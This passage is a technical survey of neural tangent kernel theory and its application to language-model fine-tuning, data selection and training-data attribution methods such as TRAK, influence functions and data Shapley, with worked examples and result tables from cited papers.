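The ordinary kernel describes how a training step changes the network's outputs. *The Global Empirical NTK* extends it to every activation inside the network, which makes it possible to study how a step changes the hidden features.

The full matrix is usually too large to compute, but it factorises into

P K P*,

where, in this formula only, K describes how changing the weights immediately affects the layers they feed, and P describes how those effects spread through the rest of the network. P* is the transpose of P. The paper proves that K depends only on the inner products of the activations that the weights multiply. One forward pass is therefore enough to calculate it. These are the same inner products, h · h′, that appear in the structured-derivatives method for computing the ordinary kernel.

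The factorisation shows how a network's current activity limits what it can learn next. Suppose a layer receives the same activations for two inputs. Any change in its weights changes its outputs equally for both. If reducing the training errors requires equal and opposite changes to those outputs, the weight updates cancel and the layer's weights stay the same. The paper calls the general effect "self-referential bias", because a training signal has a first-order effect only where it overlaps with the activity the network already produces.

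In experiments with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, the activity at initialization limited learning. The networks were very slow to learn the parts of the task that matched this activity poorly. The paper also checks the factorization on Pythia language models with up to 410 million parameters. The factorization is exact for a finite network, but only for one training step at a time. Predicting a whole training run would still require updating both factors as the network changes.

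### The case for a fixed kernel

St-Arnaud and colleagues dispute the claim that lazy networks learn no features. Small changes in individual units add up. If 10,000 units each change by 0.01, the change in the whole layer has length 1. In experiments with wide ReLU networks, this total change did not vanish as the width grew. St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that the correlation between two examples' hidden features changes during training. They therefore consider the division between lazy training and feature learning too simple.

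This point about the word "features" is reasonable, but a fixed kernel still has the same limits. In the hidden-direction example, an infinitely wide lazy network still treats all directions alike and needs about d³ examples to learn the cubic part.

The stronger defence is that a model can be useful without including everything. St-Arnaud and colleagues suggest the kernel as a baseline for very large networks, including ones too large to train in practice. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) counts kernel regression among the solvable cases that such a theory can build on, and compares these cases to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics. It treats lazy training and feature learning as two limits that each make some aspects of learning easier to understand. Arthur Jacot, who introduced the NTK with Gabriel and Hongler,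 co-wrote the paper. Comparing a network with its linearisation, trained in the same way, also helps to identify feature learning, because the difference between them shows what the changing kernel contributed.

Some of the mathematics also carries over to networks that have learned features. In kernel ridge regression, the "effective dimension" measures how many label patterns the model can fit. It is the sum of (μ/(μ + λ))² over the eigenvalues μ, where λ is the ridge term. For the earlier two-example dataset, with eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1 and a ridge of 0.1, it is 0.95² + 0.5² ≈ 1.15.

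*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar quantity, an effective dimension, from the Jacobian at the trained parameters, with a correction for the network's curvature. The paper proves that the expected gap between training and test error is at most of order √(D/N), where D is the average effective dimension and N is the number of examples. The theorem covers the squared loss with a ridge penalty, and assumes that the test set has the same inputs as the training set with fresh label noise, and that training ends at a well-behaved local minimum. If the curvature correction is zero, the effective dimension takes the same form as in kernel ridge regression, with the trained kernel in place of the initial one.

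## Is fine-tuning a pretrained model close to linear?

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller dataset, usually for a particular task. It is close to linear on some small classification tasks but clearly not on others. For models with billions of parameters, researchers have mostly measured how much the kernel changes, which is weaker evidence than comparing predictions.

Two related claims need separate evidence. One is that fine-tuning becomes nearly linear if we force the parameters to stay close to their pretrained values. The other is that we can use kernel values to identify useful training data, which could be true even if the linearised model approximated the network badly.

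### Why a pretrained model might stay in the linear range

*Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) gives the usual argument that many pretrained models' parameters change little during fine-tuning, so the first-order expansion around the pretrained parameters remains accurate. The laziness measure c = ‖y − f₀‖ · ‖H‖ / ‖J‖² suggests why this might happen. A pretrained model often gets many answers roughly right before fine-tuning, which makes ‖y − f₀‖ small. It also already has useful features, so its kernel resembles the after-kernels that predicted much better than kernels from random parameters.

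### Fourteen small language tasks

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether fine-tuning is close to linear on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model pretrained to fill in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label, and no training set had more than 384 examples. They repeated each test on five random samples of the data.

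How closely the kernel matched fine-tuning depended heavily on how the task was posed. One way to classify a film review is to add the prompt "It was" followed by a blank, and compare the model's outputs for "great" and "terrible". This turns the task into the kind of problem the model was pretrained on. The alternative is to attach a new output layer, without a prompt. On six tasks tested both ways, the kernel's accuracy without a prompt was up to 16 percentage points below that of fine-tuning, on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points.

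Malladi and colleagues checked for linear behaviour in three ways, with thresholds they chose by hand:

- Kernel regression had to reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- They put the parameter change from real fine-tuning into the linearised model, which had to show at least half of the real improvement.
- The kernel's entries had to change by less than 2 on average, relative to their starting values. This is a loose threshold, since a typical entry could triple.

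Kernel regression passed on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those 12 passed all three checks consistently. The table gives accuracies for some of the tasks, with 64 examples per label and plain stochastic gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression | Consistent kernel behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 89.7% | 89.2% | yes |
| Subj, subjective or objective sentences | 92.9% | 91.4% | yes |
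| QNLI, whether a passage answers a question | 72.8% | 67.3% | no |
| MNLI, whether one sentence implies another | 68.7% | 60.4% | no |
| SNLI, the same for image captions | 77.3% | 65.5% | no |
| TREC, type of question | 93.2% | 77.8% | no |

Malladi and colleagues blame the failures on poor prompts. For example, the TREC prompt was only a colon, and the MNLI prompt put "Maybe" between two sentences, which made the combined text ungrammatical. Their theory supports this explanation. It assumes that, with a suitable prompt, a pretrained model's error on the task before fine-tuning shrinks as the model gets wider. They prove that, under this assumption and some technical conditions, fine-tuning becomes linear as the width grows.

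The model's accuracy before fine-tuning did not reliably predict how well the kernel would do. The model started much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel did badly, and close to chance on QNLI and RTE, where the kernel did well. Malladi and colleagues call this a deeper mystery. On AG News, a news-topic task, kernel regression worked, but the learning rate that gave the best fine-tuned model was too high for linear behaviour.

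### Adam and low-rank adapters

Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. Early in training, with a small learning rate, this is roughly the same as moving every parameter by an equal amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. Malladi and colleagues show that the matching kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)),

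where x′ is the training example and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with 1 or −1.

Suppose ∇f(x) = (2, −1) and ∇f(x′) = (0.1, 3). The ordinary kernel is 0.2 − 3 = −2.8, so a gradient-descent step that raises the output on x′ lowers the output on x. The kernel for Adam replaces ∇f(x′) with its signs, (1, 1), which gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the output on x rises too. This kernel is not symmetric, since swapping x and x′ gives 0.1 − 3 = −2.9. Standard kernel solvers assume symmetry, so Malladi and colleagues also tried a symmetric version that uses the signs of both gradients. The two versions performed similarly on most tasks.

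Many people fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. One of these two factors starts with random entries and the other starts at zero. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824.

At the start, the gradient for A is Bᵀ times the gradient for W, and the gradient for B is zero because A is zero. LoRA therefore randomly projects the original gradients, and Malladi and colleagues prove that this approximately preserves their kernel when the rank is high enough. At rank 8, the typical error for a single weight matrix can be about 1/√8 (35%) of the product of the gradients' lengths, although errors in different layers partly cancel. The theorem helps to explain LoRA's success only where full fine-tuning is itself close to linear.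 LoRA also adds some curvature, because its correction is the product of two trainable matrices.

### Forcing the parameters to stay close

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to keep the parameters close to their pretrained values, now written θ₀, rather than assuming that they stay close. In the linearised model, this penalty produces the ridge term.

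The penalty pulls the parameters back with a force of λ times their distance D from the start. If the gradient of the original loss never exceeds some size g, then D grows at a rate of at most g − λD, which gives

D ≤ g(1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

The distance therefore never exceeds g/λ, however long training continues. Without the penalty, the same argument gives only the bound D ≤ gt, which grows without limit.

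Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also bound the gap between the network's outputs and the linearised model's, but this bound grows with training time. Part of the bound does not shrink even under a very strong penalty, because they compare the penalised network with a linearised model trained without the penalty. Plenk and colleagues' guarantee for wide networks with the same kind of penalty holds however long training runs.

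The experiments used RoBERTa-base with LoRA and applied the penalty only when moving back towards the pretrained parameters would also lower the loss. The table shows the results for SST-2.

| Penalty λ | Distance moved | Output gap from linearised model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
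| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The penalty kept the parameters close to their pretrained values, and up to λ = 10 it did not hurt accuracy. Its effect on linearity was much weaker. From λ = 0 to λ = 10, the distance from the pretrained values fell by a factor of 7.5, so if the gap between the network and its linearised model were due only to curvature, it should have shrunk by a factor of about 56. The measured gap shrank by 17%, and a weak penalty made it larger. The mismatch in the proof may explain this, if the experiments also compared the penalised network with an unpenalised linearised model.

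Even at λ = 50, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, was 0.32. That is about the difference between giving the same label a 90% probability and a 53% probability. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the divergence fell from 0.21 without a penalty to 0.11 at λ = 50, but accuracy dropped by 5 points. These results support a milder claim than the paper's title makes: a penalty can bring fine-tuning closer to linear, but the remaining difference can still be large.

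### Can the eigenvalues predict performance?

Kernel regression with a ridge term σ leaves a fraction σ/(μ + σ) of each label pattern unfitted, where μ is the pattern's eigenvalue. The squared training error must therefore lie between

(σ‖y‖/(μ_max + σ))² and (σ‖y‖/(μ_min + σ))².

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues therefore predict the success of fine-tuning from the condition number, (μ_max + σ)/(μ_min + σ), before training starts. They compute it from 32 training examples. For Yelp restaurant reviews, this took about 4 minutes, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

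The table shows two choices of which attention weights to train, in the same three layers.

| Task | Condition number, key weights | Accuracy | Condition number, query and value weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2,320 | 73.3% | 7,503 | 73.4% |
| SST-2 | 451 | 83.6% | 6,792 | 82.7% |
| Yelp | 39 | 88.2% | 1,336 | 88.2% |
| IMDb film reviews | 9.6 | 89.5% | 1,277 | 89.5% |

For both choices, tasks with a lower condition number had higher accuracy. But there were only four tasks, and they differ in many other ways. Within a task, the condition number was little help in choosing which weights to train. On IMDb, it ranged from 9.6 to 5,899 across four choices of weights, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues kept σ fixed, but suggest that it should change with the number and type of trained weights.

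The theorem does not really explain the pattern across tasks either. The smallest eigenvalue, μ_min, was almost always near zero, so the condition number depended mostly on the largest, μ_max. When μ_min is zero, the upper bound on the error is ‖y‖² and a larger μ_max only reduces the lower bound, so the bounds do not imply that tasks with a larger μ_max should be harder.

### Kernel stability in larger models

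Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tracked an approximate NTK while fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two language models with about 8 billion parameters each. On a financial task, the kernel matrix changed in magnitude, but its cosine similarity to the starting matrix stayed above 0.99. They call this "NTK-like" behaviour.

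A change in the kernel's size alone matters little, because multiplying the whole kernel by a constant only changes the speed of training. Wang and colleagues prove that if the kernel's cosine similarity to the starting kernel stays above 1 − ε, training follows the starting kernel with time rescaled, plus an error of relative size at most √(2ε)/(1 − ε), or 14% for a similarity of 0.99. This error is measured relative to the size of the whole kernel matrix, which depends mainly on the largest eigenvalues, so for label patterns with small eigenvalues it could be larger than the effect the starting kernel predicts.

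In the two-example dataset, for instance, if training changes the kernel value between the examples from 0.9 to 0.8, the cosine similarity between the old and new kernel matrices is 0.998. But the smaller eigenvalue doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, so the model learns the difference between the examples twice as fast.

RoBERTa's kernel can be stable during fine-tuning even when the model doesn't behave linearly. On MNLI and SNLI with 64 examples per label, the kernel passed Malladi and colleagues' loose stability test on all five samples, but on every sample the linearised model reproduced less than half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

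Wang and colleagues also compared kernel regression with fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and count it as a success that the kernel reached 90% of the fine-tuned accuracy in three domains. Adding the untuned model's average accuracy changes the picture:

| Domain | Untuned model | Fine-tuned model | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 72.5% | 77.3% | 71.6% |
| Law | 58.9% | 52.4% | 54.5% |
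| Psychology | 78.8% | 85.1% | 88.4% |

The untuned model also reaches 90% of the fine-tuned accuracy in every domain, so passing this test is weak evidence of linearity. In finance, kernel regression reproduced none of the improvement from fine-tuning.

In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The average relative change in every group of weights was at most about 1.1%. They note that this is only indirect evidence, because small changes in the weights can still rotate the kernel.

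A simple calculation supports their caution. If a random 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix roughly preserves the length of its input, an update with 1% of the matrix's Frobenius norm can change the output by about 64% of its length, provided the update is concentrated in one direction and the input lies in that direction.

Kowsher and Chen therefore also measured the cosine similarity between kernels before and after fine-tuning, at several layers and positions in the text. The similarity was 0.95 to 0.99 on BoolQ and 0.92 to 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. They built these kernels from the model's hidden states, not its parameter gradients, so the measurements show that the features changed little but do not test the NTK directly. In these experiments, they trained through only the last 100 positions in each text. They say their results do not establish exact laziness, and they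 use the theory as a guide for designing training methods.

### Using the kernel to choose training data

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to select data. They had 1,000 examples from a specialist domain, such as law or medicine, and wanted to add 9,000 useful ones from a general collection of 1.8 million. They first used the similarity of the model's hidden states to narrow the collection to 36,000 candidates. They then kept the candidates with the highest average kernel values with the domain examples.

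A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, so the full kernel would be far too large to compute. Wang and colleagues add up all the outputs and take one gradient of the sum, which gives the pseudo-NTK multiplied by a constant. They keep only the LoRA gradients, about 0.5% of the full gradient for Llama3, and project them to 8,192 numbers. The method doesn't require solving a linear system. The whole selection takes about 31 hours on one GPU, including about 27 hours to compute the hidden states for the full collection.

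They justify adding up the outputs by showing that gradients for different outputs have a cosine similarity below 0.02. This is not enough, because there are many pairs of outputs. With 100,000 outputs of similar gradient size, the interactions between outputs would total only about 2% of the terms of interest if their signs were random, but about 2,000 times those terms if they were all positive. To rule out the second case, they assume that the output weights are independent, as in the argument for the pseudo-NTK, although their models are already trained.

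The table gives average accuracy over eight tasks in medicine, finance, law and psychology.

| Training data | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 73.5% |
| 1,000 domain examples | 68.7% | 74.4% |
| The same plus 9,000 random examples | 74.3% | 72.9% |
| The same plus 9,000 chosen by hidden-state similarity | 74.9% | 75.3% |
| The same plus 9,000 chosen by loss-gradient similarity | 73.9% | 76.1% |
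| The same plus 9,000 chosen by matching short word sequences | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| The same plus 9,000 chosen by kernel value | 76.6% | 78.6% |

The paper's headline gains of 8.7 and 5.1 points are over the untuned models. For Llama3, tuning on random examples gave most of the gain, and selecting examples with the kernel added another 2.3 points. For Qwen3, random examples made the model worse, so selection mattered more. The kernel beat the best alternative for each model by 1.7 and 0.9 points.

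These results support using the kernel as a measure of similarity, but they hardly test the linearised model. The score leaves out the current errors on the examples and the inverse of the kernel matrix, which accounts for overlap between examples. In the linearised model, the inner product of two examples' loss gradients gives the immediate effect that training on one has on the loss for the other. If the method worked because it predicted those effects, selection by loss gradients should have done at least as well, but it did worse for both models.

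### Longer training and reinforcement learning

The evidence that fine-tuning is close to linear comes mostly from short runs. Malladi and colleagues' kernel for Adam applies only to early training, and they cite a proof that, with large batches, no kernel can describe Adam in general, including late in training. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained for 10 epochs in their main tests of the condition number, but their bound on linearisation error weakens as training continues.

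Kowsher and Chen's results are more encouraging. Over four epochs on ARC-Challenge, almost all the change in the hidden-state kernel happened in the first epoch. After that, its cosine similarity to the starting kernel changed by only 0.0015 on average. A kernel taken after the first epoch might describe the rest of such a run better than the pretrained kernel, but they did not test its predictions.

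All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, where the examples and labels stay fixed. In reinforcement learning, a language model usually generates its own answers and learns from rewards for them, so the answers it trains on change as the model changes. Even with a constant kernel, the closed-form prediction would not apply directly, because it requires a fixed set of inputs and labels. The kernel could still describe the effect of each small update, but predicting a whole run would also require predicting which answers the model will generate.

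## How well does the kernel predict the effect of individual training examples?

Data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if particular training examples were removed or reweighted. For the linearised model, the removal formula gives the exact answer. For real networks, kernel-based methods can usually distinguish examples that strongly affect a prediction from those that hardly affect it, but they estimate the size of each effect poorly.

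### The effect of removing one example

Let θ̂ be the parameters after training on all N examples, and θ̂₋ᵢ the parameters after training without example i. The effect of removing the example on the output at x is

Iᵢ(x) = f(x, θ̂₋ᵢ) − f(x, θ̂).

Measuring the effect of every training example directly takes one extra training run per example, or 50,000 runs for CIFAR-10. One run per example is still too few, because runs on the same data give different outputs if their random seeds differ. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained a small residual network on random halves of CIFAR-10. For a typical test image, the variance due to the seed was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of half. A single training image affects the output far less than half the dataset does. If the effects of the images add up,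 these figures imply that it would take about 86,000 runs with a typical image and 86,000 without it to reduce the noise in the difference between the two average outputs to the size of the image's effect.

Linearising the network at θ̂ avoids the retraining. The linearised model has the same outputs and gradients as the network there, so if θ̂ minimises the network's loss and that loss is convex in the outputs, θ̂ also minimises the linearised model's loss. The approximation then only has to cover the shift from θ̂ to θ̂₋ᵢ, which is much shorter than the path from the random starting parameters. The linearised model also uses the trained network's kernel, which includes the features the network has learned.

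### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) built the attribution method TRAK on this idea. It has six steps:

1. Train several models, for example on different random halves of the data.
2. For each example, reduce a model's outputs to one number, the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Compute the gradient of this number with respect to the parameters.
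3. Shorten each gradient to k numbers by random projection. Call the result φᵢ for training example i and φ(x) for the test input.
4. Add up φᵢφᵢᵀ over the training examples to get a k × k matrix A, and invert it.
5. Estimate the effect of removing example i as −(1 − pᵢ) φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φᵢ.
6. Average over the models and set small estimates to zero.

The factor 1 − pᵢ comes from the cross-entropy loss, which is log(1 + e^(−f)) in terms of the log-odds f and has derivative −(1 − p). Removing an example that the model already predicts confidently therefore has little effect. When TRAK combines several models, it averages these factors separately from the φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φᵢ terms and then multiplies the two averages.

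The small matrix A replaces the N × N kernel matrix, as in the parameter form of kernel regression. With k = 20,480, which Vary and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, A takes up 1.7 gigabytes in single precision.

As in kernel regression, the inverse accounts for overlap between examples. Suppose k = 2 and A has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because many training gradients point in the first direction and few in the second. If the test input has φ(x) = (1, 1), its inner product is 5 with a training example that has φ = (5, 0), and 0.5 with one that has φ = (0, 0.5). Including A⁻¹ in the product changes these values to 0.05 and 0.5. Removing the first example has little effect on the output because many other training gradients point in the same direction.

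TRAK also simplifies the removal formula. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the full version, which weights each term of A by the second derivative of the loss, wᵢ, and divides the estimate by 1 − wᵢφᵢᵀA⁻¹φᵢ. Park and colleagues found that omitting the weights and the divisor made little difference in practice.

The simplified formula for the effect of removing a training example leaves that example's contribution in A, which can cause a large error in a small dataset. For the model f(x) = θx, trained with the squared loss on inputs 1, 2 and 3 with labels 1, 2 and 6, A is the sum of the squared inputs, 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Removing the third example and retraining changes the output at x = 2 by −1.29, but the formula gives −0.46 because it still includes the 9 that this example contributes to A. For the first example, which contributes 1, the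 actual change is 0.099 and the formula gives 0.092. In a large dataset, few examples contribute as large a share of A as the third example does here.

### Influence functions and TracIn

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to machine-learning models in 2017. They estimate the new optimum from the slope and curvature of the loss at the old one. Removing example i leaves a slope of −∇Lᵢ, where Lᵢ is the example's loss, and dividing by the curvature gives the parameter change:

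Iᵢ(x) ≈ ∇f(x)ᵀH⁻¹∇Lᵢ.

H is the Hessian, the P × P matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. It has two parts:

H = Σ ℓ″ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + Σ ℓ′ᵢ ∇²f(xᵢ),

where ℓ′ᵢ and ℓ″ᵢ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. The first sum, called the Gauss–Newton matrix, is exactly the Hessian of the linearised model. The second contains the curvature of the network itself, and it is small if the model fits its training examples well, since every ℓ′ᵢ is then close to zero. TRAK is therefore an influence function that keeps only the first sum, drops its weights and works with projected gradients.

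For GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, H would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries. The EK-FAC method treats each layer separately and approximates its part of H by combining two much smaller matrices, one calculated from the layer's inputs and the other from the derivatives at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices have a million entries each, instead of 10¹² in a single matrix. Researchers have used EK-FAC on language models with billions of parameters.

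TracIn takes the inner product of the loss gradients of the training example and the test example at several checkpoints saved during training, then adds up these products, weighted by the learning rate. Each product gives the immediate effect of a training step, so TracIn can follow a changing kernel. However, it uses no inverse and ignores overlap between examples. In the example with φ(x) = (1, 1), it would rank the first training example above the second if their loss derivatives were equal.

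### How large are TRAK's errors?

Tong and colleagues worked out how much error each step of TRAK introduces. They assume that the labels come from a model of the same form with true parameters β*, that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and that it is well-conditioned near the optimum. They compare two extreme cases, a test example identical to training example i and one independent of all the training data. The table leaves out constants and slowly growing factors.

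| Quantity | Identical test example | Independent test example |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of removal | ‖β*‖²/N | ‖β*‖/N |
| Error from linearising | ‖β*‖²/N | ‖β*‖/N |
| Error from the removal formula | ‖β*‖²/N^1.5 | ‖β*‖/N^1.5 |
| TRAK's estimate after projection to k numbers | (k/P)·‖β*‖²/N | √(k/P)·‖β*‖/N |

The removal formula adds almost no error, but the linearisation error can be as large as the effect being estimated. The linearisation error and the effect both shrink as 1/N, so a larger dataset does not make the estimates relatively more accurate. TRAK can therefore get the exact ranking of the training examples wrong. But if ‖β*‖ is large, as Tong and colleagues expect in large models, the effects in the first column are so much bigger than those in the second that the linearised estimates still separate the two groups.

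Projection narrows the gap between the groups. The factor k/P is easiest to explain for the squared loss, where the values φᵢᵀA⁻¹φᵢ always add up to k with projection and P without it, so their average falls from P/N to k/N. Estimates for independent examples shrink only by a factor of √(k/P), so the ratio between the two groups falls from about ‖β*‖ to ‖β*‖√(k/P). The groups stay distinguishable only if k is much larger than P/‖β*‖².

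Tong and colleagues checked this on a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters. The table compares the absolute size of a weak effect from the identical case (the 5th percentile) with that of a strong effect from the independent case (the 95th percentile). A ratio below 1 means the groups overlap.

| Method | Identical, 5th percentile | Independent, 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
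| Retraining | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| Linearised model | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| TRAK, k = 150 | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| TRAK, k = 100 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| TRAK, k = 50 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| TRAK, k = 20 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

Linearising made both values 1.6 to 1.8 times too large. Multiplying every effect by a similar factor does not change their order, and examples with larger true effects did tend to have larger linearised effects. Projection distorted the ranking more, and the correlation between TRAK's estimates and the true effects dropped quickly as the projection dimension k fell. Experiments on CIFAR-10 gave qualitatively similar results.

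The main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, which is rarely true of neural networks. An appendix contains a preliminary analysis of the opposite case, with a ridge term. Vary and colleagues, for example, applied TRAK to GPT-2 small with 4,656 training passages and k = 2,048. Here k/P is about 1/60,000, so the formula would shrink the gap between the groups by a factor of about 250. That is probably too pessimistic, because with more parameters than examples, the values that add up to P in the theory cannot add up to more than N. The relevant fraction is therefore closer to k/N, or 0.44.

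### Testing predictions by retraining

Because the effect of one example is so hard to measure, the standard test removes many at once. Park and colleagues introduced this test, called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, each usually half of it, and retrain the model several times on each subset. For each test example, they add up the method's estimated contributions from the training examples in each subset and compare these totals with the retrained models' average outputs. The score is the Spearman rank correlation between the totals and the outputs, averaged over the test examples.

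If the contributions of training examples are additive, the ordinary correlation across subsets equals the correlation between the estimated and true contributions of individual examples. Large contributions affect this correlation most, so a method can score well without ranking the small ones correctly.

Vary and colleagues ran this test on three models. One was BERT, an older language model, which they fine-tuned on QNLI. WikiText-2 is a collection of Wikipedia articles.

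| | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | BERT, QNLI | GPT-2 small, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 50,000 | 50,000 | 4,656 |
| Random halves | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| Runs per half | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Test examples | 2,000 | 2,000 | 481 |
| Seed variance relative to subset variance | 3.43 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Highest correlation possible with 5 runs per half | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The last row follows from their formula for the effect of noise. Noise divides the correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the variance ratio in the row above and R is the number of runs per half. With five runs, a common choice, even a perfect method would reach only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10. Scores from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable, and low scores on CIFAR-10 are partly due to noisy measurements.

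The three attribution methods use different information:

| Method | Models | Gradients | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | Trained on random halves | All parameters, projected to between 2,048 and 20,480 numbers | One k × k matrix |
| EK-FAC | Trained on all the data, final checkpoint | Convolutional and linear layers | Approximated layer by layer |
| TracIn (BERT and GPT-2 only) | Trained on all the data, five or six checkpoints | Projected to 1,024 or 16,384 numbers | None |

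On GPT-2, EK-FAC scored 0.464, close to the 0.468 that earlier work reported. This score used attributions averaged over ten models and five retraining runs per subset. Converting it to an ordinary correlation and correcting for seed noise gives about 0.5, so the estimates account for roughly a quarter of the variation in outputs between subsets. They are useful for finding influential passages, but are far from accurately predicting what retraining would do.

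The attributions also vary from one trained model to the next, which is why all three methods improve with averaging. On CIFAR-10, this variation was largest for TRAK with a single model. Predicting how well an average over many sets of attributions would score took five sets for TRAK and two for the other methods.

Vary and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the computation the test needs. They estimated the seed noise from two runs per subset instead of averaging it away, and reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also removed a bias that comes from using few subsets. For a true score of 0.46, the usual estimate is on average about 19% too low with four subsets and about 1% too low with 100. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate from 32 subsets was as accurate as the uncorrected estimate from 96.

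The LDS compares a method's estimates with an average over newly trained models, so it cannot evaluate attributions for a specific checkpoint, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. Someone investigating why a deployed model gave a certain answer usually cares about that specific checkpoint.

Zhang and colleagues also found that gradients from untrained models still gave informative attributions, so these methods must partly detect similarities that the architecture captures without training. Replacing the target model with one of the same architecture but a different size also worked well. Using randomly chosen architectures of other kinds did not, even when the researchers trained the substitute to imitate the target's outputs.

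Gradients from some layers of a network are also more useful than those from others. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and calculated the LDS separately for 128 groups of parameters. Some groups scored well and others contributed almost nothing. Different groups were best at tracing an image's subject, style and background to the right training images. Li and colleagues improved several attribution methods by learning a weight for each group.

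The exact removal formula for the linearised model does not include such weights, so the improvement suggests that the approximation's errors differ between layers. According to Li and colleagues, the likely causes are the approximate Hessian, checkpoints that have not reached a minimum of the loss, and information lost in projection.

### Dividing credit among examples

Removing one example at a time gives misleading results when examples resemble each other. In the dataset of two examples with labels (1, 1), the model predicts the test output almost as well with either example alone as with both. Removing either one therefore changes little, so neither seems valuable, even though the model would predict zero without any examples.

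Data Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this problem. Imagine adding the training examples one at a time, in random order, and retraining after each addition. An example's value is the average improvement at the moment it joins:

vᵢ = average over all orderings of U(B ∪ {i}) − U(B),

where B is the set of examples that came before i and U measures the performance of a model trained on a given set.

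In the two-example dataset, let the test label be 1 and let U be minus the squared error. U is −1 with no examples, −0.0025 with only the first, −0.0225 with only the second and −0.0028 with both. The first example improves U by 0.9975 if it is added first and by 0.0197 if it is added second, so its value is the average, 0.509. The second example's value, calculated the same way, is 0.489. Measuring each example's value by removing it alone from the full dataset gives 0.0197 for the first and −0.0003 for the second.

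An exact Shapley value averages over every ordering of the training examples. There are too many orderings to compute, so researchers use a random sample. Each sampled ordering of 2,000 examples still takes up to 2,000 training runs. FreeShap, which Jingtan Wang and others introduced in 2024, replaces each run with a kernel regression. It computes the empirical kernel once, at the pretrained parameters and for only one of the model's outputs. For each set of examples, it then selects the matching rows and columns of the kernel matrix and solves a linear system with a ridge term.

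With N = 2,000 examples, processing one complete ordering takes about N⁴/12 operations, or 1.3 × 10¹², if the solver factorises every matrix from scratch. Updating the previous factorisation each time an example is added would reduce this to about N³. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* proposes a faster method, LRFShap, which keeps only the r largest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix and their eigenvectors. This gives each example r features, so every system has r equations regardless of how many examples have been added.

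The same paper compares LRFShap with FreeShap on BERT, Llama-2 and an image classifier. In the data-selection test, both methods were used to choose the most valuable examples, and LRFShap counted as comparable if its average accuracy was at most one percentage point below FreeShap's. The largest speedup under this condition was 22.3 times, for BERT on MNLI with 1% of the eigenvectors. The speedup ranged from 2.4 to 16.8 times for BERT on other datasets, and was 1.4 times for Llama-2 on QQP, a set of paired questions.

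LRFShap's speedup over FreeShap varies partly because both methods stop going through an ordering of the training examples once performance is close to that of the full dataset, and give the remaining examples no credit. With Llama-2, FreeShap often stopped early, so there was less time to save. Keeping too many eigenvectors could make LRFShap slower than FreeShap.

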